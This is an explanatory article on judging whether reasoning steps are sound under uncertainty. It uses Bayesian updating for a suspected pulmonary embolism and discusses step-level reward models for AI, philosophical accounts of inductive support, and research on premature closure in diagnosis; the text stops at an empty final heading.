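# Judging whether a reasoning step is valid under genuine uncertainty

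## What is a reasoning step, and who or what checks it?

A reasoning step is one claim or decision in a written chain of reasoning. In a mathematical proof, a step either follows from the lines before it or does not. In medical diagnosis and many other fields where people must act on incomplete information, the evidence often supports a conclusion only to a degree. A step can then go wrong by claiming too much or stopping too soon, even when the final conclusion is true. Medical teachers have long had to judge such steps. Developers of artificial intelligence now have to as well, because they train language models (the programs behind chatbots) partly on scores for individual steps in the models' written reasoning.

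### One patient and one blood test

A patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. One possible cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Based on the history and examination, the doctor estimates the prior, or pretest, probability of an embolism at 15%. The doctor then orders a D-dimer test, which measures a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 95%, so 95 of every 100 patients with an embolism test positive, and a specificity of 40%, so 40 of every 100 patients without one test negative.

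These figures are illustrative, not clinical guidance, but they are close to published ones. van Es, Takada and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism*, pooled sixteen studies covering 28,305 patients with a suspected embolism. They found an embolism in 16% of the patients, ranging from 7.1% to 40% between studies. *Current Challenges in Diagnosis of Venous Thromboembolism* lists a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 45% for the D-dimer test at its standard threshold. Sensitivity was lower, at 87.4%, among the 1,316 emergency patients in *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments*.

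Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining the prior with the test result. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* gives, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing the first by the second removes P(E), which is usually the awkward term. What remains is the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

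The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive test, this equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), according to the clinical guide *Likelihood ratios*. For a negative test, it equals (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity.

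| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176 | 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58 | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 |
| Posterior odds | 0.279 | 0.022 |
| Posterior probability | 0.279 / 1.279 = about 22% | 0.022 / 1.022 = about 2% |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 2,000 such patients, 300 have an embolism and 1,700 do not. The test is positive for 285 of the 300 and 1,020 of the 1,700, so 285 of the 1,305 patients who test positive, or 22%, have an embolism. Of the 695 who test negative, 15 have an embolism, about 2%.

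The step "the test is positive, so this is an embolism" is therefore a bad one, because a doctor who took it with every such patient would be wrong almost four times in five. It is a bad step even for the 285 patients who do have an embolism, because the doctor had no information at that point to distinguish them from the other 1,020. Physicians use the term "premature closure" for the habit of settling on a conclusion before the evidence justifies it. A sound step would be "the probability has risen from 15% to about 22%, which is reason enough for a scan". Current practice follows this reasoning. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) recommends imaging after a raised D-dimer and treats a normal one as making an embolism unlikely. According to van Es and colleagues, about 70% of patients sent for imaging turn out not to have an embolism.

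Clinicians make this kind of mistake. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 553 primary care practitioners overestimated the probability of disease before and after a test. The 414 Istanbul doctors in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* did the same in all six clinical scenarios they were given. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* found that most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result.

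Whether a step is good also depends on the patient. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, works through a prostate cancer blood test with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from a prior of 80% to about 98% for an 80-year-old man, but a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5% stays below 5%. Inferring "probably cancer" from a positive result is therefore fair for the older man and a serious error for the younger one.

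### Rival explanations, and what another test could settle

The likelihood ratio of 1.58 is low because so many patients without a clot also test positive. Evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats as central to Bayesian reasoning. A raised D-dimer undermines few of the alternatives to a clot. Doctors keep track of these alternatives in a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, ideally with a likelihood for each. For the breathless patient, the list might include pneumonia, heart failure and asthma as well as the embolism. A step that raises the probability of one condition has to lower the combined probability of the rest.

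Another test would resolve some of the uncertainty about the patient, and the usual next one is CT pulmonary angiography, a scan of the lung arteries with injected contrast dye. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* (Thomas, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial of 773 patients in which the scan had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%. If the scan's errors are unrelated to those of the blood test, a positive scan would raise the patient's probability of embolism from 22% to about 85%, and a negative one would lower it to about 5%. While a test this accurate is available, reasoning that ends at 22% has stopped early, and the better step is to order the scan.

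Other uncertainty would remain whatever tests the doctor ordered. Newer scanners show smaller clots than older ones did, and Thomas and colleagues report that the clinical significance of these small clots is still unclear. Even a perfect image of a tiny clot would not establish that it caused the breathlessness or that treatment would help the patient. The honest step is to state how much is unknown and take that into account when deciding.

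### Judging a step, and saying how sure one is

A verifier is a person, program or AI model that judges whether a step or an answer is acceptable, such as a senior physician who reads a trainee's notes. To judge a step fairly, a verifier should consider only what its author knew when making it. If the trainee made a reckless inference, it was still reckless even if a scan confirms it an hour later.

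*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates a programmatic check, which applies a fixed rule, from a learned verifier, an AI model that predicts a verdict from examples and can therefore be fooled. In the patient's case, a program could confirm that prior odds of 0.15 / 0.85, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, come to 0.279. A person or a learned model would have to judge whether 15% was a reasonable starting probability.

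Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often such claims prove true. If a doctor gives each of many patients a 22% chance of having an embolism, about 22 in every 100 of them should have one. One patient's outcome can't show whether an estimate was calibrated, because calibration is a property of many claims together. Calibration also depends on the setting. van Es and colleagues built a formula that predicts each patient's probability of an embolism, and overall the ratio of observed to predicted cases was 0.99, which is close to perfect. For a new group of patients, however, their prediction interval for that ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.79, so one hospital could see little more than half the cases the formula predicts and another nearly 80% more than it predicts.

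A hedge is wording or a number that limits how strongly a claim is made, such as "possibly", "we cannot exclude" or "about 22%". Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a second model score each solution a language model produced, and withheld the answer when the score fell below a threshold. When every question was answered, 14.1% of final answers were wrong. Withholding the lowest-scoring 30% reduced the error rate to 2.7%, and withholding half reduced it to 1.5%. But abstention leaves those questions unanswered, whereas a hedged estimate such as "22%" still gives a doctor something to act on.

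### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

A language model first learns by predicting text. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the standard version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A process reward depends on the steps, and usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), an AI model trained to score each step of a chain of reasoning.

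For the breathless patient, an outcome reward would give full credit to "the test is positive, so this is an embolism" whenever the patient had one. Faulty steps can also lead to right answers in arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues trained one model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people. On grade-school word problems, the two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's had at least one faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In one solution, the first model worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, asserted that "there are 2 days in a day", and reached the correct total of 12 for two days. The size of the gap in faulty steps is uncertain because people disagreed about what counts as a bad step, even in school arithmetic.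 The first model's rate ranged from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made step checking prominent. The team paid people to label steps in solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the team trained a PRM on them. The PRM's step scores were multiplied together to estimate the probability that every step in a solution was correct. Choosing among many candidate solutions to each test problem, the PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than a model trained on final answers alone. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*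 (2023) described this as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but in the experiments the PRM only ranked finished solutions, and the team left the model that wrote them unchanged.

### Why step checking began with mathematics

Mathematics suited this research for several reasons, few of which carry over to the clinic. The first is that the rules for a valid step are explicit. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short proof that, for any statements A and B, A implies that B implies A. The proof assumes A and then B, repeats A from the first line, and concludes that B implies A. A named rule justifies each line, and no later discovery can weaken any of them. In the clinic, a swollen leg or a clear pneumonia on an X-ray would immediately change the "about 22%" inferred from a positive D-dimer.

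Answers in mathematics are also easy to check. Every answer in the word problems was a whole number, so a computer could mark it by matching characters. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right steps. Uesato and colleagues expected this link to be weaker in other fields, and Lightman and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how far their results would generalise beyond mathematics.

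Researchers have since applied the method there anyway. *BioPRM* (2026) presents a verifier for the steps of laboratory protocols in biology and cites earlier verifiers for scientific and medical reasoning. For models that carry out tasks in a series of actions, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of a single action "is not clear-cut", so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Relying on outcomes brings back the original problem for a diagnosis under uncertainty, because a good step can precede a bad outcome and a lucky guess can precede a good one.

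### Labels with two values

Step labels have changed less than the subjects they are applied to. Rahman and colleagues have their verifier mark each mathematical step "correct" or "incorrect". *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to medicine, with 113,910 labels that each mark a step "+" or "-". The benchmark catches faults that an outcome reward would miss, as in one example where a chain of reasoning includes an invented laboratory result but still identifies the right tumour. Overconfident claims are one of its fourteen types of error. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, but later counted it as either positive or negative.

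None of these labels records how strongly a step should be asserted. After the positive D-dimer, a doctor or a model might write "an embolism is now somewhat more likely, at about 22%", "an embolism is likely", or "this is an embolism". A verifier with two labels can accept the first sentence and reject the other two, but it then gives the mild overstatement and the gross one the same mark. It would also give that mark to a step that understated the result by dismissing it as meaningless. The number between 0 and 1 that a PRM gives each step is its estimate of the probability that the step deserves a "+". A PRM could therefore score the first sentence 0.99 when the patient's chance of having an embolism is 22%.

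## What makes a step valid when its conclusion is only probable?

The labels "valid" and "invalid" are not enough for judging reasoning steps, because some good steps are not deductively valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the usual definition: an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. "Everyone with an embolism has a raised D-dimer, this patient's D-dimer is normal, so this patient has no embolism" is valid, although its first premise is false. "This patient's D-dimer is raised, so this patient has an embolism" is invalid. The raised D-dimer is still a reason to take the possibility of an embolism more seriously, and a standard for clinical reasoning has to count it as one.

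### From entailment to support

According to Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, perception and many other familiar kinds of reasoning justify conclusions without guaranteeing them. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn its conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives medical diagnosis as an example. Because such reasoning can justify its conclusions, Pollock calls the long philosophical tradition that required good reasoning to be deductively valid "thoroughly discredited".

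A defeasible argument can lose its force in more than one way. A clear pneumonia on an X-ray would give the doctor a different explanation for the breathlessness. A call from the laboratory saying that its analyser had been reading high all morning would not, but it would make the positive D-dimer very weak evidence. Even careful reasoning of this kind sometimes reaches a false conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* mentions a competent but mistaken diagnosis of a rare disease.

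In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated evidential support as partial entailment. If a hypothesis is true in every possible state of the world that fits the evidence, the evidence entails it. If it is true in three quarters of those states, under some chosen weighting, the evidence supports it to the degree 3/4. Of the 1,305 patients counted earlier who test positive, 285 have an embolism, so a positive D-dimer supports an embolism to the degree 0.22.

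"Support" can also mean the change that the evidence makes to the probability, here from 15% to 22%. A result can support a diagnosis in this sense and still leave it improbable, and a diagnosis can be very probable on the evidence even though the latest result did not raise its probability.

### Five tests for a step

Unlike a step in a proof, which fails if it does not follow from earlier steps, a step to a probable conclusion can fail in at least five ways. Each row below gives a sentence about the breathless patient that fails in one of these ways.

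| Test | Sentence that fails | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Are the premises true? | "The D-dimer is normal, so an embolism is unlikely." | The D-dimer was positive. |
| Do the premises bear on the claim? | "The patient is short of breath, which favours an embolism over heart failure." | Both conditions cause breathlessness. |
| Is the strength of the claim proportionate? | "The D-dimer is positive, so this is an embolism." | The evidence supports about 22%. |
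| Does the step use all the relevant evidence already known? | "The D-dimer is positive, so the chance of an embolism is about 22%," written after an X-ray showed pneumonia. | The figure ignores the X-ray. |
| Does the step keep live alternatives? | "An embolism is now at 22%, so we can stop thinking about anything else." | The other 78% belongs to pneumonia, heart failure, asthma and other causes. |

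Checking the premises is separate from checking the inference. Carnap (1953), in *Inductive Logic and Science*, points out that "the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/5" is incomplete until the speaker adds "on such and such evidence". The completed statement describes a relation between evidence and hypothesis that holds whether or not the evidence is true. "Given a positive D-dimer, the chance is about 22%" would therefore remain correct even if the laboratory had mixed up two samples, and a verifier who checked only the inference would pass it.

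A premise is often merely doubtful. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the sample came from this patient, and would return to a 15% estimate for an embolism if it came from someone else. The probability of an embolism is then 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 15%, or about 21%. A small doubt about weak evidence changes the probability little, but the same doubt about a decisive scan would change it much more.

Whether a premise bears on a claim depends on the alternatives being considered. Breathlessness helps distinguish a pulmonary embolism from good health, but hardly from heart failure, which also causes it. A finding that is equally probable under two hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change their relative odds.

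Dismissing the positive D-dimer as meaningless also fails the test of proportion, because the result raised the probability by almost half. If a verifier penalised only overstatement, the authors it checks would learn to understate everything.

### Which evidence a step has to use

Two probable arguments can both have true premises and still contradict each other, which valid deductive arguments cannot do. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, discusses a man, Jones, who is between fifty and sixty, an age group in which a known share of people will live another fifteen years. Jones is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, a group in which the share is lower. These facts seem to give him two different chances of living that long. Similarly, the breathless patient belongs to a group in which 15% have an embolism and to a smaller group, those who also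 test positive, in which 22% do.

Carnap's answer in 1950 was the requirement of total evidence. *The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) says that a person estimating the probability of a hypothesis should condition it on all the relevant evidence available to them. Irrelevant facts can be left out because they would not change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* says that he placed the requirement in the methodology of induction. On that view, it governs how people apply inductive logic.

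If the X-ray has already shown pneumonia, the doctor has to include it. Suppose this finding is a third as common among patients with an embolism as among those without, and has no other connection with the D-dimer result. The odds then fall from 0.279 to 0.093, and the probability from 22% to about 9%. The requirement also means that each finding should count only once. The doctor's 15% already reflects the breathlessness, so counting it again after the blood test would inflate the estimate.

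A proof by the statistician I. J. Good gives a reason to prefer a larger body of evidence to a more comfortable smaller one. Schurz reconstructs the proof and illustrates it with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 20% overall, 95% after the barometer falls and 15% otherwise. Carrying an umbrella gains 3 units if it rains and loses 1 if it does not. Someone who ignores the barometer expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 from carrying the umbrella, and so leaves it at home every day. Someone who takes it only when the barometer has fallen expects 2.8 on those days and loses nothing on the others. Good proved in general that using extra evidence can never lower the expected value of the best available decision, provided that obtaining the evidence does not itself reduce the payoff. Evidence already in the patient's record meets that condition. The proof does not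 settle whether to order another test, because a test has costs.

Suppes distrusted the requirement. He observed that forecasters estimate probabilities all the time without listing their evidence, and that deductive logic has no comparable rule. He thought that for someone whose beliefs already obey the probability axioms, the puzzle about Jones disappears once it is clear that the probabilities before and after learning a fact are different. Schurz replies that real people are far from this ideal. They recall a few cues and estimate from those, so a rule requiring them to recall the rest is useful.

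Suppes's practical point still applies to a verifier, because it would be unreasonable to fail every step that does not include the whole record. A workable version of the test is to name a specific finding that the author had and ask whether including it would have changed the claim.

### Hedges as parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin treated hedges as part of an argument's structure. His scheme starts with data, the facts a person appeals to, and a claim, the conclusion. A warrant justifies the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. A rebuttal lists the circumstances in which the step would fail. The qualifier, a word such as "presumably" or "probably", shows how strongly the data and warrant support the claim.

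In the patient's case, the data are the positive D-dimer, and the claim is that a clot is blocking an artery in the lungs. The warrant is that people with such clots test positive more often than people without them, and its backing is the research on the blood test. The qualifier is "somewhat more likely than before, at about 22%". The rebuttal might be "unless the pneumonia explains both the symptoms and the result".

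Under Toulmin's scheme, a verifier can mark a hedge right or wrong. "Possibly" in front of "an embolism" is a statement about the strength of the evidence, and it can be too weak or too strong. Leaving the qualifier out also conveys a strength, since "this is an embolism" reads as a claim of near certainty. A qualifier can correct how strongly a conclusion is stated, but it can't make an irrelevant premise relevant. "The patient is short of breath, which possibly favours an embolism over heart failure" is more modest than the version in the table, but its premise still doesn't bear on the comparison.

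### How doubt accumulates

In a chain of reasoning steps, the conclusion of one step becomes a premise of the next, and any doubt about it carries over to the next step. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) asks what a person should think about the conclusion of an argument they know is valid when they are unsure of its premises.

The philosopher Ernest Adams developed an answer, using a result that Suppes had proved in 1966. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. In a deductively valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

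U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

If a valid argument has ten premises, each 95% probable, their uncertainties of 5% add up to 50%, so the conclusion is at least 50% probable. The worst case arises when no two premises are false together. Out of 100 equally likely situations, each premise is then false in a different five, so some premise is false in 50, and the conclusion could be false in all 50. If the premises are independent, some of the errors coincide, and all ten premises are true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

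| Premises at 95% each | Minimum probability of the conclusion | Minimum if premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

These figures are lower bounds, since the conclusion may be more probable for other reasons. The bound also assumes that each step is valid. A defeasible step adds further doubt, which Suppes handles with a second rule: if B has probability p, and A has probability r given B, then A has probability at least r × p. A doctor who is 95% sure that a scan shows a clot, and 85% sure that a patient with such a scan has an embolism, can be at least about 81% sure of the embolism.

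Adding up the premises' uncertainties overstates the doubt when some premises are unnecessary or can substitute for one another. Suppose a doctor concludes that a patient has a raised D-dimer and a recent risk factor for clots. The record contains the D-dimer result (5% uncertain), an operation last month (10%), a long flight last week (10%) and a sister's asthma (20%), for a total of 45%. The asthma is irrelevant, and dropping it reduces the bound to 25%. Either the operation or the flight would be enough to establish the risk factor. A refined version of the theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on logic and probability, therefore counts each at half weight, which lowers the bound to 15%.

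*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) shows that someone who accepts steps one at a time can end up with beliefs that are each reasonable but cannot all be true. A writer believes every statement in their new book, but says in the preface that it must contain errors, because readers have corrected their earlier books. A doctor who signs a handover note with twenty entries is in the same position. If each entry is 95% probable and they are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong, so the doctor could sensibly stand by each entry while expecting a mistake somewhere in the note.

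Makinson tentatively proposed that each belief can be rational even when the set of beliefs is not, and he admitted that this implication was perhaps unwelcome. Using probabilities removes the apparent contradiction, since a 95% probability for each entry is consistent with a 36% probability for all twenty. His 2012 paper *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* treats combining separate conclusions into one as unreliable, but partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule.

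A verifier that simply accepts every step scoring above some threshold discards the remaining doubt about each one, which is what Makinson warned about. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did for mathematics, keeps track of that doubt. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give the 60% shown in the table.

### Scoring a step by what earlier claims entail

Multiplication does not settle how to score a step that depends on a doubtful one. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ARES, which separates base claims, given in the problem, from derived claims, inferred by a language model. A second model, the entailment model, scores how strongly a set of premises entails a claim, from 0 to 1. For example, given the premises "Sarah put on her running shoes", "she stretched by the sidewalk" and "the sun was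 setting", it might give the claim "Sarah is going for an evening run" a score of 0.85.

ARES then works through the chain many times. In each run, it scores the first derived claim against the base claims and keeps that claim as a premise with a probability equal to its score. A claim that scores 0.2 is kept in about one run in five. ARES scores each later claim in the same way, against the premises kept so far in that run. A step's final score is its average score over all the runs.

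Suppose a model writes "the D-dimer is positive", then "this is an embolism", then "the patient needs treatment for an embolism". Suppose also that the entailment model gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.2, and gives the treatment claim 0.95 when the diagnosis is among the premises and 0.1 when it is not. The treatment claim then scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27. A verifier that assumed the diagnosis was correct would score it 0.95.

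The "guarantees" in the paper's title cover sampling error, not the accuracy of the entailment model. For a chain of ten derived claims, 265 runs are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its exact value, with 90% probability. If the entailment model is inaccurate, that exact value includes the model's errors, and more runs only bring the score closer to it.

You et al. compared ARES with simpler methods on four collections of reasoning chains. The table gives macro-F1 scores with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising sound steps and recognising faulty ones.

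| Collection | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees: synthetic chains of abstract rules | 0.903 | 0.628, one judge reading the whole chain |
| CaptainCookRecipes: cooking steps with an ingredient removed | 0.633 | 0.589, each step against the base claims only |
| DeltaBench: long chains written by language models | 0.708 | 0.699, each step against all earlier claims |
| PRMBench: mathematical solutions, some with inserted errors | 0.640 | 0.643, one judge reading the whole chain |

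ARES has its large advantage on ClaimTrees, which the team built to contain errors that spread to later steps. In one example, a chain used a rule that did not exist and then applied a real rule to the result. The whole-chain judge caught the invented rule but gave the next step full marks, while ARES gave both steps zero. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 0.89 or above, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On the two collections of more natural reasoning, ARES was about level with the best alternative. The team attributes this to errors spreading less there. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES led only on ClaimTrees. Both models are weak by current standards, so a better entailment model might change these comparisons.

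ARES suits diagnosis better than two labels do because, on the same evidence, it can give "this is an embolism" a low score and "an embolism has about a 22% chance" a high one. But it covers only some of the listed tests. It relies on outside judgments of whether the base claims are true, and usually just treats them as true. It also leaves out premises at random. This is harmless in a chain of fixed rules, where losing a premise can only weaken a conclusion, but in medicine, leaving out "the X-ray shows pneumonia" would make an embolism look more likely, which violates the requirement of total evidence. In the main experiments, each base claim had a 5% chance of being left out. Keeping all the base claims worked better on ClaimTrees when the entailment model gave graded scores, and would prevent facts in a patient's record from being dropped. An inferred claim such as "this is probably pneumonia"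 would still be left out of some runs.

### When nobody knows the exact prior

Nearly every figure for the patient depends on a pretest probability of 15%, and no doctor knows that number to the nearest percentage point. One objection is that real reasoners have no exact priors, so nobody can meet a standard that requires them. Much of the standard still applies if the doctor can give only a range.

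Suppose the доctor's starting probability could lie anywhere from 7.1% to 40%, the very wide range that van Es and colleagues found across studies. A positive D-dimer raises those two figures to 11% and 51%. "This is an embolism" is not justified anywhere in that range, since to be 95% sure after this result, the doctor would have needed to be 92% sure before it. "Probably an embolism" needs a prior above 39%, so it is defensible only at the very top of the range. "More likely than before" is right for every prior except 0 and 1. The verifier can no longer mark 22% right and 27% wrong, and it should accept either from a doctor who can defend the starting probability.

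Checking whether a premise is true doesn't require a prior for the diagnosis. Whether a finding bears on the claim depends on the likelihood ratio, and often only on whether that ratio is above or below 1. The same comparison shows whether an omitted finding was relevant, though judging how much it mattered requires at least a rough range for the ratio. Deciding which alternative diagnoses to keep considering requires a ranking and some agreement about how improbable a condition must be before a doctor can drop it. That threshold depends partly on how dangerous the condition is, which can't be determined from its probability.

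Rankings without numbers settle fewer comparisons. In his 1945 paper, Carnap defined a relation, "at least as well confirmed as", that holds only when every admissible way of assigning probabilities agrees. By this definition, "an embolism or pneumonia" is at least as well confirmed as "an embolism" on the same evidence, because the first claim is true whenever the second is. The relation cannot rank an embolism against pneumonia, because some assignments favour one and some favour the other.

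Adams's bound doesn't require exact probabilities either, and it holds whether or not the premises are independent. If a doctor can say only that each of ten premises is at least 95% probable, the conclusion is still at least 50% probable. But the bound does require a minimum probability for each premise. Two premises described only as "more likely than not" might each be 51% probable, and the bound would then guarantee only a 2% probability for a conclusion that depends on both.

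## Why can a step be wrong when the diagnosis is right?

A step can be wrong when the diagnosis is right because each step applies a rule that would also cover other patients. The rule behind "the D-dimer is positive, so this is an embolism" is right for only about 22 of every 100 patients like this one. Even if a scan later shows that this patient has an embolism, the rule is still wrong for most patients like this one.

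A slower rule would be to order the CT scan, which has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%, and follow its result. The table compares the two rules, assuming the scan's errors are unrelated to the blood test's.

| Per 100 patients with a positive D-dimer | Declare an embolism at once | Scan, then follow the result |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism, correctly diagnosed | 22 | 18 |
| Embolism, missed | 0 | 4 |
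| No embolism, correctly cleared | 0 | 75 |
| No embolism, wrongly diagnosed | 78 | 3 |
| Right in total | 22 | 93 |

Both rules lead to the same correct diagnosis for 18 patients, so a grader who saw only the diagnosis would score the rules equally on those cases. On any of the 4 patients whose clots the scan misses, that grader would score the hasty rule higher, even though the careful rule is far better overall.

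A doctor may know more than the sentence shows. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) points out that the steps of clinical reasoning usually happen fast and that doctors rarely document them. If an experienced doctor is rightly 90% confident because of something in the patient's appearance, that doctor is following a better rule than the written one. A verifier can judge only what is written, so it should mark the step as unsupported and accept it once the doctor adds the missing observation.

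### Premature closure and its neighbours

Declaring the embolism at once is premature closure. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines this as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) emphasizes that the clinician decides before gathering enough information to rule out other causes. Neither definition requires the diagnosis to be wrong.

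A doctor can also write the same sentence in the notes because of several other faults. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, describe anchoring as focusing too early and too heavily on an initial finding. A doctor who has anchored on the D-dimer might order an X-ray, see pneumonia and barely lower the estimated probability of an embolism. Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for evidence that fits the favoured diagnosis and to discount the rest, as when the doctor asks about long flights and leg pain but not about fever. A doctor who lacks knowledge might believe that only people with clots test positive, and reason carefully from that belief to the wrong conclusion. In premature closure, the doctor knows that pneumonia is possible and has the means to check for it, but stops without checking.

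### What a file of errors can show

Graber and colleagues studied 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine. They found the cases through voluntary reports, hospital quality reviews and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. The team reviewed the records for each case, interviewed the doctors where possible, and sorted the contributing factors into three groups. "No-fault" factors alone explained seven cases. In the other 93, the team counted 548 factors that were either system-related, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, or cognitive, meaning faults in the doctor's knowledge, data gathering or reasoning.

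System-related factors contributed to 65% of the errors and cognitive factors to 74%, and almost half of the cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. But cases averaged nearly six factors each, so the frequency of premature closure does not show that it would have produced an error alone.

All 100 cases were known errors, so the study cannot show how often the same shortcut succeeds. Suppose doctors settle early on 1,000 patients and are right about 950 of them, and fully investigate another 1,000 and are right about 980. Of the 70 errors, 50 (71%) involve premature closure, even though settling early succeeded 95% of the time. To find that success rate, a researcher would have to examine the correct diagnoses too.

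### Faults recorded beside correct diagnoses

Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, did look at successes. They reviewed 70 recorded sessions in which 25 first-year doctors at an Australian hospital treated a computerised mannequin, with trained staff acting as colleagues. The four scenarios were fluid on the lungs after knee surgery, internal bleeding, an opioid overdose and dangerously low blood sugar. During each session, the "nurse" or "patient" asked questions such as "what are you thinking?" to draw out the doctor's reasoning. Two critical-care specialists then watched the recordings and rated seven kinds of cognitive error, counting an error as present only if they agreed on it.

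The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, which the paper gives as 85.1% (a figure that fits a total of 67 sessions, not 70). But the assessors recorded a median of three kinds of error per session. They found premature closure in 78.6% of sessions, anchoring in 75.7%, and in 90% "search satisfying", which means failing to look for further diagnoses, causes or complications after finding one. They recorded premature closure in all but 15 of the 70 sessions, so at least 42 of the 57 correct diagnoses came from sessions with that error.

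Some of those 42 sessions may have contained sound reasoning. The assessors scored premature closure on two statements: that the doctor did not consider a thorough differential diagnosis, and that the doctor tended to anchor on a salient feature early on. Neither statement addresses whether the evidence already justified stopping. For an unconscious diabetic patient with a very low blood sugar reading, a short list of alternatives may be reasonable. The second statement also describes anchoring, so the strong association the team reports between anchoring and premature closure comes partly from the questionnaire itself.

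Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, gave online cases about hormonal diseases to 24 practising doctors who were not hormone specialists. The doctors misdiagnosed 52 of the 111 cases they completed, and the researchers attributed nine of these errors mainly to premature closure. One doctor diagnosed migraine in a patient whose adrenal glands were producing too much of a hormone, without opening any laboratory result or scan. The doctors spent a median of 199 seconds on test findings when they were wrong and 250 when they were right, but their median confidence was 8 out of 10 either way. The researchers assigned causes only to the wrong answers, so this study, too, doesn't show how often doctors closed early and were right.

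### An experiment on stopping early

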